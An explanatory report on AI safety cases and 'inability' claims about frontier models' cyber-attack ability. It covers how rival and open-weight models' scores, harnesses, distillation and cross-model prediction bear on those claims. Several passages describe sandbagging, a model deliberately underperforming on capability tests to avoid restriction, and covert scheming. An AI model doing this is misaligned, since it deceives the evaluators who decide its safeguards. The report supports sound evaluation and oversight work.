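# Rival and open-weight model performance as evidence about a deployed model's capabilities

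## What an inability claim asserts and how another model's result bears on it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a stated way. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since followed. Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models began to use them around 2024. The simplest argument these developers can make is an inability claim, which is the claim that a model cannot do a specified dangerous thing well enough to cause serious harm, even with its safeguards removed.

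A developer supports such a claim with tests of its own model. Occasionally, another company releases a model of about the same general ability that does what the developer had ruled out for its own. The developer may then have less reason to believe the claim or to care about it, even though its own model has not changed.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and presume a system unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. In their worked sketch, the objective is a chance below one in ten million per year that the model causes an event killing 1,000 people or more. The scope includes an allowance for later improvement, such as a year's expected gains from better prompts and agent software. When real improvements, which can come from outside the company, use up that allowance, the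 developer has to write a new case.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, explain inability with a robber and a diamond. The robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, so nobody needs to lock the diamond up. If the robber can walk but sits in jail, the argument is one of control. If he is free and able but firmly law-abiding, it is one of trustworthiness. (Their fourth kind, deference, means taking a credible AI adviser's word for it.)

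An inability claim has to hold even without a model's safeguards, so testers switch them off. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, reports a trial run this way. The two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Only Sol's failure could support an inability claim, and failures are hard to interpret. Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer can prove a model has an ability by having it perform the task, but a model that fails may not have revealed what it can do.

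A developer's policy defines what counts as too able by setting capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of that industry body has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. OpenAI's framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company said it could not rule out the Critical level for its coming model Astra. A developer that cannot rule out a level cannot claim inability at that level and must argue from its safeguards instead.

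### The cyber template, from top claim to test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out what a full inability argument for cyberattack would look like. They label each node with a letter: C for a claim, A for the argument that breaks a claim into smaller ones, E for evidence, and D for a defeater, a known way the evidence could fail to support the claim. An x in a claim's label marks it as a side-claim, an assumption that the reasoning at that level needs.

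Claim C1.1 is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It has two subclaims, one about conventional attacks (C2.1) and one about novel attacks (C2.2). Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so C2.2 relies on a promise to monitor the model and the wider threat landscape (E2.1), to revise the safety case if the monitoring finds a problem (E2.2), and to take the model offline in an emergency (E2.3). Feakins and colleagues object that C2.2 is linked directly to this evidence, without an argument for why the evidence is enough.

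The template covers the conventional branch in detail, dividing it into risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In its main example, C3.1, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst or engineer, who has little knowledge of security and can spend at most $1,000 and several weeks. The claim is that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience, at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Developers need to test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with the least demanding attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.

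Evaluators cannot have a model attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that should predict the real ability. The proxy tasks here are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set covers finding vulnerabilities (C4.1) and another covers exploiting them (C4.2). Together they form a dangerous-capability test, which evaluators use to judge whether a model could help cause severe harm.

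Each task set needs a score threshold based on human performance, so evaluators should know how a non-expert and an apprentice would score with only internet search. Side-claim C4.x is that the tasks and thresholds are good enough for failure to count as evidence of inability. Goemans and colleagues list one defeater of this claim, that evaluators under commercial pressure could pick tasks on which the model does badly.

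The next claim, C7.1, is that the model scored below the threshold on the test in a given set-up, such as an automated run in which a human may step in with hints. Independent reviewers can check the result for errors (E7.1).

C7.x, a side-claim to C7.1, is that the evaluators elicited the model's abilities as fully as the risk model requires. If C7.x is false, the safety case can be wrong even if the score is accurate.

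Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance a model can give, through prompts, tools, agent software or further training. For example, a tester might give the model a debugger, let it retry failed exploits and train it on worked solutions. Pasting in the puzzle and grading the first reply involves barely any elicitation.

Poor elicitation misses latent capabilities, which are abilities that a model has, or could show with modest extra work, but that testing has not revealed. A limit on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) can hide such an ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* capped each task at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Under the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

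Goemans and colleagues group the ways C7.x can fail into two kinds. The first is "prosaic underelicitation", where the evaluators draw less capability out of the model than the attacker in the risk model foreseeably could. C8.1 claims that this did not happen. How much effort the evaluators need to make therefore depends on the attacker. A modest effort may be enough if the attackers are amateurs, but if they are states, the evaluators should keep improving prompts, tools and training until doing so stops producing gains. Even then, a state may have better training data than the evaluators do (D8.2).

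The second is sandbagging (C8.2), in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. A model might detect that it is being evaluated and leave out an exploit it could have written, because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought sandbagging very unlikely in the models of that time. They suggest checking for it by training the model further on worked solutions (E8.3), since an ability would be hard to hide during such training.

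Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show the relevant abilities on DeepMind's own tasks. They found only weak support for the broader claim that it lacked those abilities in deployment, which is the claim a deployment decision depends on. They also found no proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed on the tests.

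### Where other models enter

Most of the template concerns a single model. The main exception is E8.2, which supports the claim of adequate elicitation. Evaluators are to monitor public leaderboards, such as that of the capture-the-flag benchmark Cybench, as well as developer forums and new papers, for enhancements people are applying to similar deployed models. If a new planning loop doubles a similar model's score, the evaluators should try it on their own model.

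Goemans and colleagues admit that this view is always imperfect, because some actors have reasons not to disclose their improvements (D8.1). This matters more than its one sentence in the template suggests, because a company with better agent software has as much reason to advertise its score as to keep the software secret. The score may then be the only evidence of the improvement that outsiders see. Under E8.2, evaluators look to methods, and no node includes a rival's score alone as evidence, even though such a score plainly bears on C7.x.

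A comparator is a model whose results serve as evidence about another model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the Chinese model Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model given a known vulnerability can develop a complete working exploit. Any of these models could be a comparator for any other, though some would be poor ones.

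Some of the models used for comparison, such as Meta's Llama 3, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. Developers cannot effectively recall these models because copies persist. Goemans and colleagues therefore call for more foresight in safety cases for open-weight models.

The template also refers to other models less obviously, in its definitions of attackers. The technical non-expert has access to "commercial AI models and basic AI-enabled tools", but the threshold depends on what such people can do with internet search alone. The difference between the two baselines was probably small in 2024. Once a commercial model can write working exploits, it matters a good deal which baseline the developer means.

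Goemans and colleagues recommend guarding against hidden improvements with conservative thresholds, set low enough that a better method found later would not make the model dangerous. A score far below the threshold also guards against this. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* adds that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, partly because sandbagging and doubts about the tests matter more there.

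### Two questions about one result

In an imaginary case, a developer tests a model called Heron on 50 cyber exploitation tasks. The threshold is 25 solved, about what apprentices manage with internet search. Heron solves 15. The harness, meaning the software, tools, prompts and compute budget of the test, is a simple agent program with 2 million tokens per task. The developer signs an inability claim for the technical non-expert and releases the model.

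Four months later a rival company announces Kestrel. The two models score within a few points of each other on general tests of coding, mathematics and science. Kestrel solves 32 of the same 50 cyber tasks, and its developer publishes little about the harness.

Kestrel's score of 32 is some reason to doubt the claim that Heron cannot do this. If two models are close on nearly everything else but 17 tasks apart here, Heron's evaluators may have missed something. The gap could instead come from training that Kestrel had and Heron never got, and finding out which explanation is right takes further work. How much Kestrel's result lowers the credibility of the claim about Heron depends on how similar the models are and how similar the tests were.

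Whether it still matters if Heron can help with such attacks depends on who can get that ability, and on what terms. Suppose that Kestrel is on sale to anyone with a credit card and helps with such attacks when asked. The data analyst in the risk model can now get that help from Kestrel, so anything Heron might contribute adds less to the danger than it would have four months earlier.

Either effect can easily occur without the other. Kestrel's result is just as good a reason to doubt Heron's score if Kestrel's developer never releases the model, although attackers then gain nothing from it. If the ability instead appears in a specialised hacking program that doesn't resemble Heron, attackers gain a great deal, but Heron's developer learns almost nothing about Heron.

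Public reactions to a capability result tend to focus on its consequences. In spring 2026 AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10, and no earlier model had finished it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took this to mean that the head start promised to defenders was shrinking, and Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) stressed that GPT-5.5 was generally available. Both points are fair, but a third company with a model of similar general ability and an inability claim on record had a more pressing need to ask whether its own tests had missed the capability.

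The same score can also be good evidence of what a similar model might be able to do but poor evidence of what an ordinary customer can obtain. AISI ran the December 2026 trial with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, which is the right condition for the first question. But the results may badly overstate what customers can obtain, and AISI warns that they do not reflect what the models do in public deployment with safeguards engaged.

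A developer who asks only how worried to be about Heron now confuses two effects of Kestrel's result. The result makes the inability claim less credible, which is a reason to retest Heron and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. It also makes the claim less important, which is a reason to leave things alone. If the developer combines these effects into a single level of concern, they can cancel out, so the developer concludes that the risk is about the same and leaves the safety case unchanged. The safety case then contains a claim that the developer has less reason to believe and has not retested. If Kestrel's developer later withdraws the model or adds safeguards that work, Heron's abilities will matter as much as they did at release, and the only evidence about them will be the old score of 15.

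## Choosing comparable models and putting their results on the same footing

Kestrel's 32 solved tasks cast doubt on Heron's 15 only to the extent that the two models and their tests were alike. In this hypothetical case, the models have similar general test scores, which is one meaning of "similar scale". People also call two models similar because they took about as much computing power to train, have about as many parameters, or were released around the same time. Two models can match on one of these measures and differ on another, and outsiders can check only some of them.

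### What "similar scale" can mean

| Measure | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers rarely publish it, so outsiders have to guess | Outsiders can estimate it if the developer states the amount of training text |
| Parameter count | Usually secret | Anyone can read it off the download |
| General benchmark score | Public, but often the developer's own figure | Public, and anyone can rerun the test |
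| Release date | Public | Public |
| Training data | Mostly secret | Usually secret too |
| Reasoning budget | Customers choose a level, but the provider decides what it means | The user controls it |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. (This leaves out later stages, such as practice on coding problems, which can be expensive in their own right.)

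As training methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2026 matches one trained with 4 × 10²⁵ in 2024. Some developers therefore track "effective compute", which counts better methods as extra compute. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy from a nonprofit evaluator, the developer runs quick tests each time effective compute doubles.

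Regulators have the same problem with fixed compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most advanced. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice doubt that this will stay true. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years.

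If Kestrel is the newer model, its success may come from training methods that Heron's developer didn't have, which would be a reason to think Heron lacks the ability. But prompts and agent software also improve between releases, and those improvements work on older models too. An auditor needs to know which kind of progress occurred.

Parameter counts are easy to get for open-weight models but hard to interpret, because many models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters work on any one token. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* lists DeepSeek R1 at 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active at a time, and Qwen3 32B at 32 billion, all active. DeepSeek R1 therefore has about 21 times as many total parameters as Qwen3 32B, but only about 16% more active ones.

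General benchmark scores are probably the best starting point for choosing comparable models, because they measure what training produced, regardless of how much compute or ingenuity went into it. But they are weak evidence about any one skill. In Fort's tests, GPT-OSS-120b worked out a subtle bug in the OpenBSD operating system but failed a short Java exercise that the smaller GPT-OSS-20b passed. How well general scores predict a particular dangerous ability depends on the ability and has to be estimated statistically.

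A benchmark score also depends on the reasoning budget, which is how much text the model may produce while working towards an answer. The same model can perform very differently on low and high settings. Someone who matches Heron and Kestrel on general scores should check that both developers published those scores at the settings they used for the cyber test.

### What the EU Code treats as similar

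The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The chapter's glossary defines a "similar model" as one that a developer assumes, based on the public or private information it has, to have "materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances". (Propensities are a model's tendencies, and affordances are things like its tools and computing power.) The definition doesn't mention compute or parameters.

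Appendix 2 is stricter. It lets a developer skip some of the work on a new model if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. The older model has to qualify as a "safe reference model" for the risk in question, which takes three things:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has the report.
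- The developer relying on it has enough visibility into its architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted with the developer's own models, and with any model for which the developer holds everything a full assessment would need, including the parameters.
- Nobody has other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm, if it scores no higher than the reference model on both general benchmarks and benchmarks specific to the risk, and if no known difference between the two would materially raise the risk. The developer has to leave a wide safety margin where information is missing or measurements are unreliable. A model that qualifies is exempt from independent outside evaluation, among other requirements.

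All this reasoning is for concluding that a model is safe because it resembles another. A developer looking at Kestrel needs to infer danger from resemblance, and the same criteria don't simply carry over.

A developer can infer that a new model is safe from a safe reference model that is at least as capable. To infer that its own model may be dangerous, it needs a dangerous rival that is no more capable than its own model. If Kestrel were well ahead of Heron on general tests, its score of 32 would be unsurprising and would cast little doubt on Heron's 15, but if Kestrel were slightly behind Heron, the same 32 would be alarming. The developer also has to leave out risk-specific scores when judging whether the models are comparable. Heron's low cyber score is what is in doubt, so its developer can't cite it as proof that the models differ.

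Safeguards also need different treatment. The Code is about risk, and effective safeguards can make a model's risk acceptable. An inability claim is supposed to hold with the safeguards removed, so Kestrel's result shouldn't be set aside just because its safeguards differ from Heron's.

The hardest part is missing information. Appendix 2 counts it against the developer, who can't rely on another model's good record without access to that model's internals. If the developer could require the same access before accepting evidence of danger, it could ignore every closed rival, because competitors don't share their parameters. The caution behind the access rule points to a looser standard for such evidence, something like the glossary's "similar model", which relies on whatever information is available.

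The Code takes one step in this direction. If a reference model loses its safe status, a developer that relied on it has six months to find another reference or complete the work it had skipped on its own model. A developer that saved work by claiming Heron was similar to Kestrel can't easily abandon that claim when Kestrel turns out to be dangerous.

### When one model has learned from another

Two models can also be alike because of distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's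 o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

Suppose that Kestrel's developer trained it on Heron's answers to security questions. If Kestrel then writes working exploits, it may have learned how from those answers, and Heron can probably write them too. Distillation doesn't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, so if Kestrel beats Heron by 17 tasks out of 50, the gap needs explaining, and Heron's evaluators may have missed some of its abilities.

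The other possibility is that Kestrel learned the skill elsewhere. Qwen2.5-72B was already capable before it was trained on any of o1's answers, and much of what it can do must come from its earlier training. It helps to know what the transferred answers were about, because a student that learned mathematics from Heron but is also good at hacking is weak evidence about Heron's hacking ability. The evidence is also weaker if Heron is the student and Kestrel the teacher, since a student may pick up only part of what its teacher can do.

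Suppose another rival, Merlin, also solves about 32 of the tasks. Two successes are better evidence than one if the two developers worked separately. But if both trained their models on outputs from the same teacher model, the successes may have a single cause, and an auditor should count them as little more than one. Both models could even have learned memorised test answers from that teacher.

Documents that Reuters reviewed show that Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. They also show that a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o generate plans for coordinating AI agents, then used those plans to train a smaller model. Results from the Qwen models and the team's model are not fully independent evidence, because OpenAI models generated training material for both.

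Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official said that Washington regards it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, so a developer that trains on those outputs has a reason not to disclose it, and an auditor will often have to record a rival model's lineage as unknown.

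### What has to match in the test

Even well-matched models can have scores that aren't comparable, because they were tested differently. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, and they warn that these mix different prompts, reasoning budgets, harnesses and benchmark versions. Citing Biderman et al. (2024), they report that scores shift by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts, and by more than 5 points between harnesses. On Heron's test, 5 points is two or three tasks. Heron and Kestrel are 34 points apart, so variation of this size would not explain the gap.

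Some harness effects are much larger. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test set in unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard set-up, according to the test's owner, ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That difference of almost 30 points within a single model is nearly as big as the gap between Heron and Kestrel, and it can reverse a ranking. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up, which puts Astra either 21 points ahead of it or almost 9 behind. The 70.3% is the better figure for comparing Astra with Fable, because both models used the standard set-up, while the 100% is the better figure for judging what Astra can do.

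Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, and its appendix is a useful list of the ways such tests differ.

Benchmarks with the same name can contain different tasks. CVE-Bench contains 40 web applications with known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI runs only 34 of them and doesn't give the model the source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI also rebuilt its own capture-the-flag test between its o3 and GPT-5 models, so Epoch AI had to separate the results from before and after the change.

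The number of attempts matters more than readers tend to expect. Evaluators write "pass@k" for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task one time in ten scores 10% at pass@1, 57% at pass@8 and 81% at pass@16. Epoch AI found that most of its benchmarks count single attempts, while Anthropic's test on smart contracts allows eight and OpenAI's simulated networks allow sixteen. Pass@16 better represents an attacker who can retry freely. The safety case must allow the rival model the same number of attempts as the deployed model.

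A token cap can hide an ability altogether, as AISI found when it lifted its cap on GPT-5.5. But results from unequal budgets are still comparable if the model with the smaller budget had already stopped improving. Epoch AI used AISI's network tests only if they were run with 100 million tokens, but it made an exception for the old GPT-4o, whose performance had levelled off well before its limit of 10 million.

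The tools and the target's defences also have to be the same for both models. ExploitGym and ExploitBench set the same kind of task, but ExploitGym turns off the target's standard security protections and ExploitBench leaves them on. The models' own safeguards, which are separate from these protections, also need to be in the same state.

Unless evaluators check for refusals, a safeguard that makes a model refuse will look like a lack of ability. The Code requires developers to give their evaluation teams the means to find refusals and software bugs that might artificially lower a score. In one test of DeepSeek R1 by the security company Semgrep, reported in *Needles and haystacks* (2026), three of eight runs came back empty or refused, and a score that counted those runs as failures would not measure ability alone.

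Prior exposure to a benchmark's answers can inflate a model's score. A model trained on the solution to a puzzle may solve that puzzle without being able to solve a new one like it. The answers to an old public benchmark have had more time to enter a later model's training data, so a later rival's lead on that benchmark deserves some suspicion.

Finally, a score has to be attributed to the right version of a model. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement over whether GPT-5.5 equalled Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to there being two versions of Mythos Preview. Evaluators had run some benchmarks on an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5. The April version, which went to Anthropic's partners, was much stronger. Both models also scored close to the maximum on some of the benchmarks, so a real difference could not show up in those scores. The Code addresses the confusion over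 versions by specifying that a comparison between models always refers to a single version of each.

### A disputed match: small open models and Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. As its main example of that ability, Anthropic reported that Mythos had found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and written a working attack on its own. A function that checks network credentials copies data into a 128-byte space without checking the length, so an attacker can overrun the space and take over the machine.

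Within days, Stanislav Fort, founder of AISLE, which sells AI security systems, reported that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis. All eight models tested had spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters. The Decoder covered the results under the headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, which went well beyond what the tests showed.

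The small models did not face the same task as Mythos. Fort gave each model only the faulty function, with notes explaining that its input came from the network, and asked for an assessment in a single reply. For an OpenBSD bug, the prompt included a hint to consider "wraparound", which is central to that bug. Anthropic's system had to search whole projects. Fort acknowledged this limit, calling the results an upper bound on what the models would do unaided, and argued that any well-designed system narrows the search before a model looks closely. That is a fair point about what attackers could build, but the test still isn't equivalent to the one Mythos faced, because somebody who already knew where the flaw was had narrowed the search.

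A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability after the flaw had been fixed. Fort reran the test with the repaired function, and three of the models labeled it vulnerable every time. Their success on the faulty code is therefore almost worthless as evidence, since they gave the same answer for both versions. Cloudflare, one of the companies with access to Mythos, likewise says that models asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code contains any. A test of this kind therefore needs clean code as well as faulty code.

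Semgrep, which sells code scanning and so has its own stake in the result, replied on 17 April. It tested five models, three of them leading closed models, eight times each, giving them the whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability. None got the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD bug fully right. When Semgrep cut the input to the single function, results improved sharply, which supports the suspicion that the models in Fort's test owed much of their success to Fort's selection of the code.

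Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports reproducing the FreeBSD finding and others, with mixed results elsewhere. It used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are large and closed, so the result is not evidence of what small open models can do.

Fort answered the objection about hand-picked code with a better experiment, described in *System Over Model*. A simple scanner takes a whole file, has a model write a briefing on it, searches for common types of bug and then reviews each finding several times. Fort ran the scanner with six models, three of them open-weight, on both the faulty and the repaired file. All six found the FreeBSD flaw at least once in three runs, and five of them never flagged it in the repaired version. Size was a poor guide to performance here, as Qwen3 32B did worse than the model with 3.6 billion active parameters. The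 scanner's prompts were tuned for this general class of bug, though not for this particular one.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran the same scanner with two open-weight models over about 50 files. Both seemed to miss the famous flaw but usually caught it when the relevant steps were rerun, so a single run would have led to the wrong conclusion. False alarms were the bigger problem. One model's run produced 30 findings, of which only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the famous flaw. Adding a step that checked whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw cut the 30 findings to five, with no change of model.

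The most carefully matched test is *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, May 2026). It gave three models the same files for six bugs linked to Mythos, the same read-only tools, the same budgets and three attempts per bug. GPT-5.5 found the target in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and the open-weight Kimi K2 in none, although Kimi proposed more candidate bugs than either of the others. The paper labels the Claude model "Opus 4.7", but the identifier it lists is dated May 2025 and appears to belong to the much older Opus 4.

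These are the results for the FreeBSD flaw alone:

| Test | What the models received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The faulty function, with notes | 8 of 8 models found it |
| Semgrep, function only | The faulty function, plain request | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 explained much of it in 8 of 8 runs each |
| Semgrep, whole file | The whole file, plain request | GPT-5.4 explained part of it in 2 of 8 runs; no other model made it the main finding |
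| Fort, second test | The whole file, through a scanner | Each of 6 models found it in 1 to 3 of 3 runs |
| clearbluejar | About 50 files, through Fort's scanner | Both models missed it at first; reruns on the one file mostly caught it |
| David and Gervais | Two files, with tools and a fixed budget | GPT-5.5 found it in 3 of 3 attempts, Claude in 1, Kimi K2 in none |

So the original claim was wrong as most people understood it. Small models that find a flaw in a function someone hands them have not done what Mythos did. Fort's later, narrower claim that a cheap model in a decent scanner can find this flaw in a whole file holds up reasonably well.

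For anyone maintaining an inability claim, the most instructive comparison is between GPT-5.4's results with two different setups. With the whole file and a plain request, it partly succeeded in two of eight runs. With the whole file and Fort's scanner, it succeeded in all three runs and didn't flag the repaired code. The graders differed and there were few runs. Still, a developer who had tried only the plain request might have claimed that its model couldn't find such bugs, when a weekend's work on a scanner would have shown that it could.

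None of these tests ran Mythos in the same harness as the other models, so they can't show how far ahead it was. The choice of bugs also favors Mythos. Every bug in David and Gervais's set is there because Anthropic credited Mythos with finding it, which gives Mythos a perfect record by construction and leaves out whatever it missed. David and Gervais conclude that the public evidence doesn't separate the model's ability from how elaborate the search was and how much money was spent on it. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* concludes that the harness and the model each make a large difference, which seems the most likely reading.

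The dispute is also almost entirely about finding flaws. According to Epoch AI, Mythos's lead is clearest in exploiting them, and Fort's small models only described how an attack might work, without tools to build one. Heron's 50 tasks test exploitation, so its developer would learn very little about them from a headline about small models and Mythos.

### Running the rival in one's own harness

When test conditions differ, the best solution is for the developer to test the rival model on the same tasks, with the same tools, budget and graders. Heron's developer, for example, would run Kestrel in its own simple agent program with 2 million tokens per task.

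If Kestrel still solves about 30, Kestrel's harness did not cause the published gap, and the developer has to look for a difference between the models or in how well the program suits each of them. A drop to 17 should not reassure the developer, because it would mean that a better harness helps a model much like Heron solve about 15 more tasks, and Heron might gain as much.

A shared harness can still favor one model. Heron's developer has probably tuned its harness to Heron, just as the adapted ARC-AGI-3 set-up suited OpenAI's models. Two comparisons are worth reporting: one with both models in the same harness, and one with each model in its best known harness.

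All this is straightforward with an open-weight rival, because the developer can download a fixed copy, set the budget, train away refusals and repeat the test as often as it likes. Testing can also be cheap. *Code-Augur* (2026) ran its elaborate bug-finding harness with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro and found a bug in the wolfSSL encryption library that Mythos had reported first. The run took two and a quarter hours and cost $1.39.

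Closed rivals can be much harder to test. The same team also ran its harness with a closed Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but couldn't test Mythos, to which Anthropic restricted access, or its public relative, Fable, whose guardrails blocked security research. An outside tester usually can't switch guardrails off, and can't be sure that the provider won't change the model between runs. A closed rival's score in one's own harness is therefore a lower limit. If Kestrel solves 32 tasks through its public interface, it can solve at least 32. If it solves 10 and refuses 25, the developer has learned mostly about Kestrel's guardrails.

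Government testers can sometimes find out more. AISI tested the Astra models without their safeguards, which no competitor could have arranged. An institute with that kind of access to both Heron and Kestrel could run them side by side and report the difference without giving either company the other's model. Without such a comparison, Heron's developer has only the published 32 and a list of test conditions it couldn't establish, and it shouldn't assume that every one of them favoured Kestrel.

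## Predicting a model's score from the scores of other models

Heron solved 15 of 50 cyber tasks and Kestrel solved 32. Other models have probably taken the same test, and Heron's developer can use their results to estimate what a model of Heron's general ability should score. If Heron scored below the estimate, the difference is its shortfall. The estimate only makes sense because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on nearly all the others.

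### Why scores move together

In a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, knowing half of a row helps a great deal in guessing the other half, which it wouldn't if the benchmarks measured unrelated skills. Principal component analysis measures how much it helps. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second that accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. Each weighted sum is called a "component".

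*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on common tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second component gave more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflected programming.

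Their aim was to predict performance on harder tasks. An ordinary scaling law relates performance to training compute, and researchers have to fit it separately to each family of models, because some developers get more out of their compute than others. Ruan and colleagues put the components in between:

S = θ · log(C) + ν

logit(E) = β · S + α

*C* is a model's training compute, *S* is its short list of component scores, and *E* is its error rate on the harder task. The logit, explained below, stretches percentages. θ and ν differ from family to family, while β and α depend only on the task. The second equation is therefore the same for every developer, and anyone who knows a model's ordinary benchmark scores can use it without knowing the compute. Ruan and colleagues call this an observational scaling law. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance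 on two collections of agent tasks.

Other researchers have found the same pattern, though their estimates of its strength differ. Ilić and Gignac (2024), as summarised by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, found that a single factor explained 85% of the variance among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, used only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and found that the first component explained about half the variance.

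These percentages depend heavily on which models and tests are in the table. A very small model scores lower than a very large one on almost every test, so a sample that includes both will show a strong general factor. Leading models span a much narrower range, so an auditor comparing a handful of them should expect a figure closer to Burnham's than to 85%.

### How BenchPress fills in a missing score

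The most thorough recent attempt at prediction is BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method for estimating the missing scores in their table of public results. Their raw collection covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with more than 90% of the cells empty. They merged near-duplicates, then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with results for at least eight models. The resulting table has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 of its 11,172 cells (23.3%) filled.

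It first converts each percentage score *s* into a logit:

logit(s) = ln(s / (100 − s))

The logit transform turns a score of 50% into 0, 73% into about +1 and 27% into about −1. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.2 logits, while going from 94% to 99% adds 1.8, which makes sense if the last few tasks on a test are much harder than the rest.

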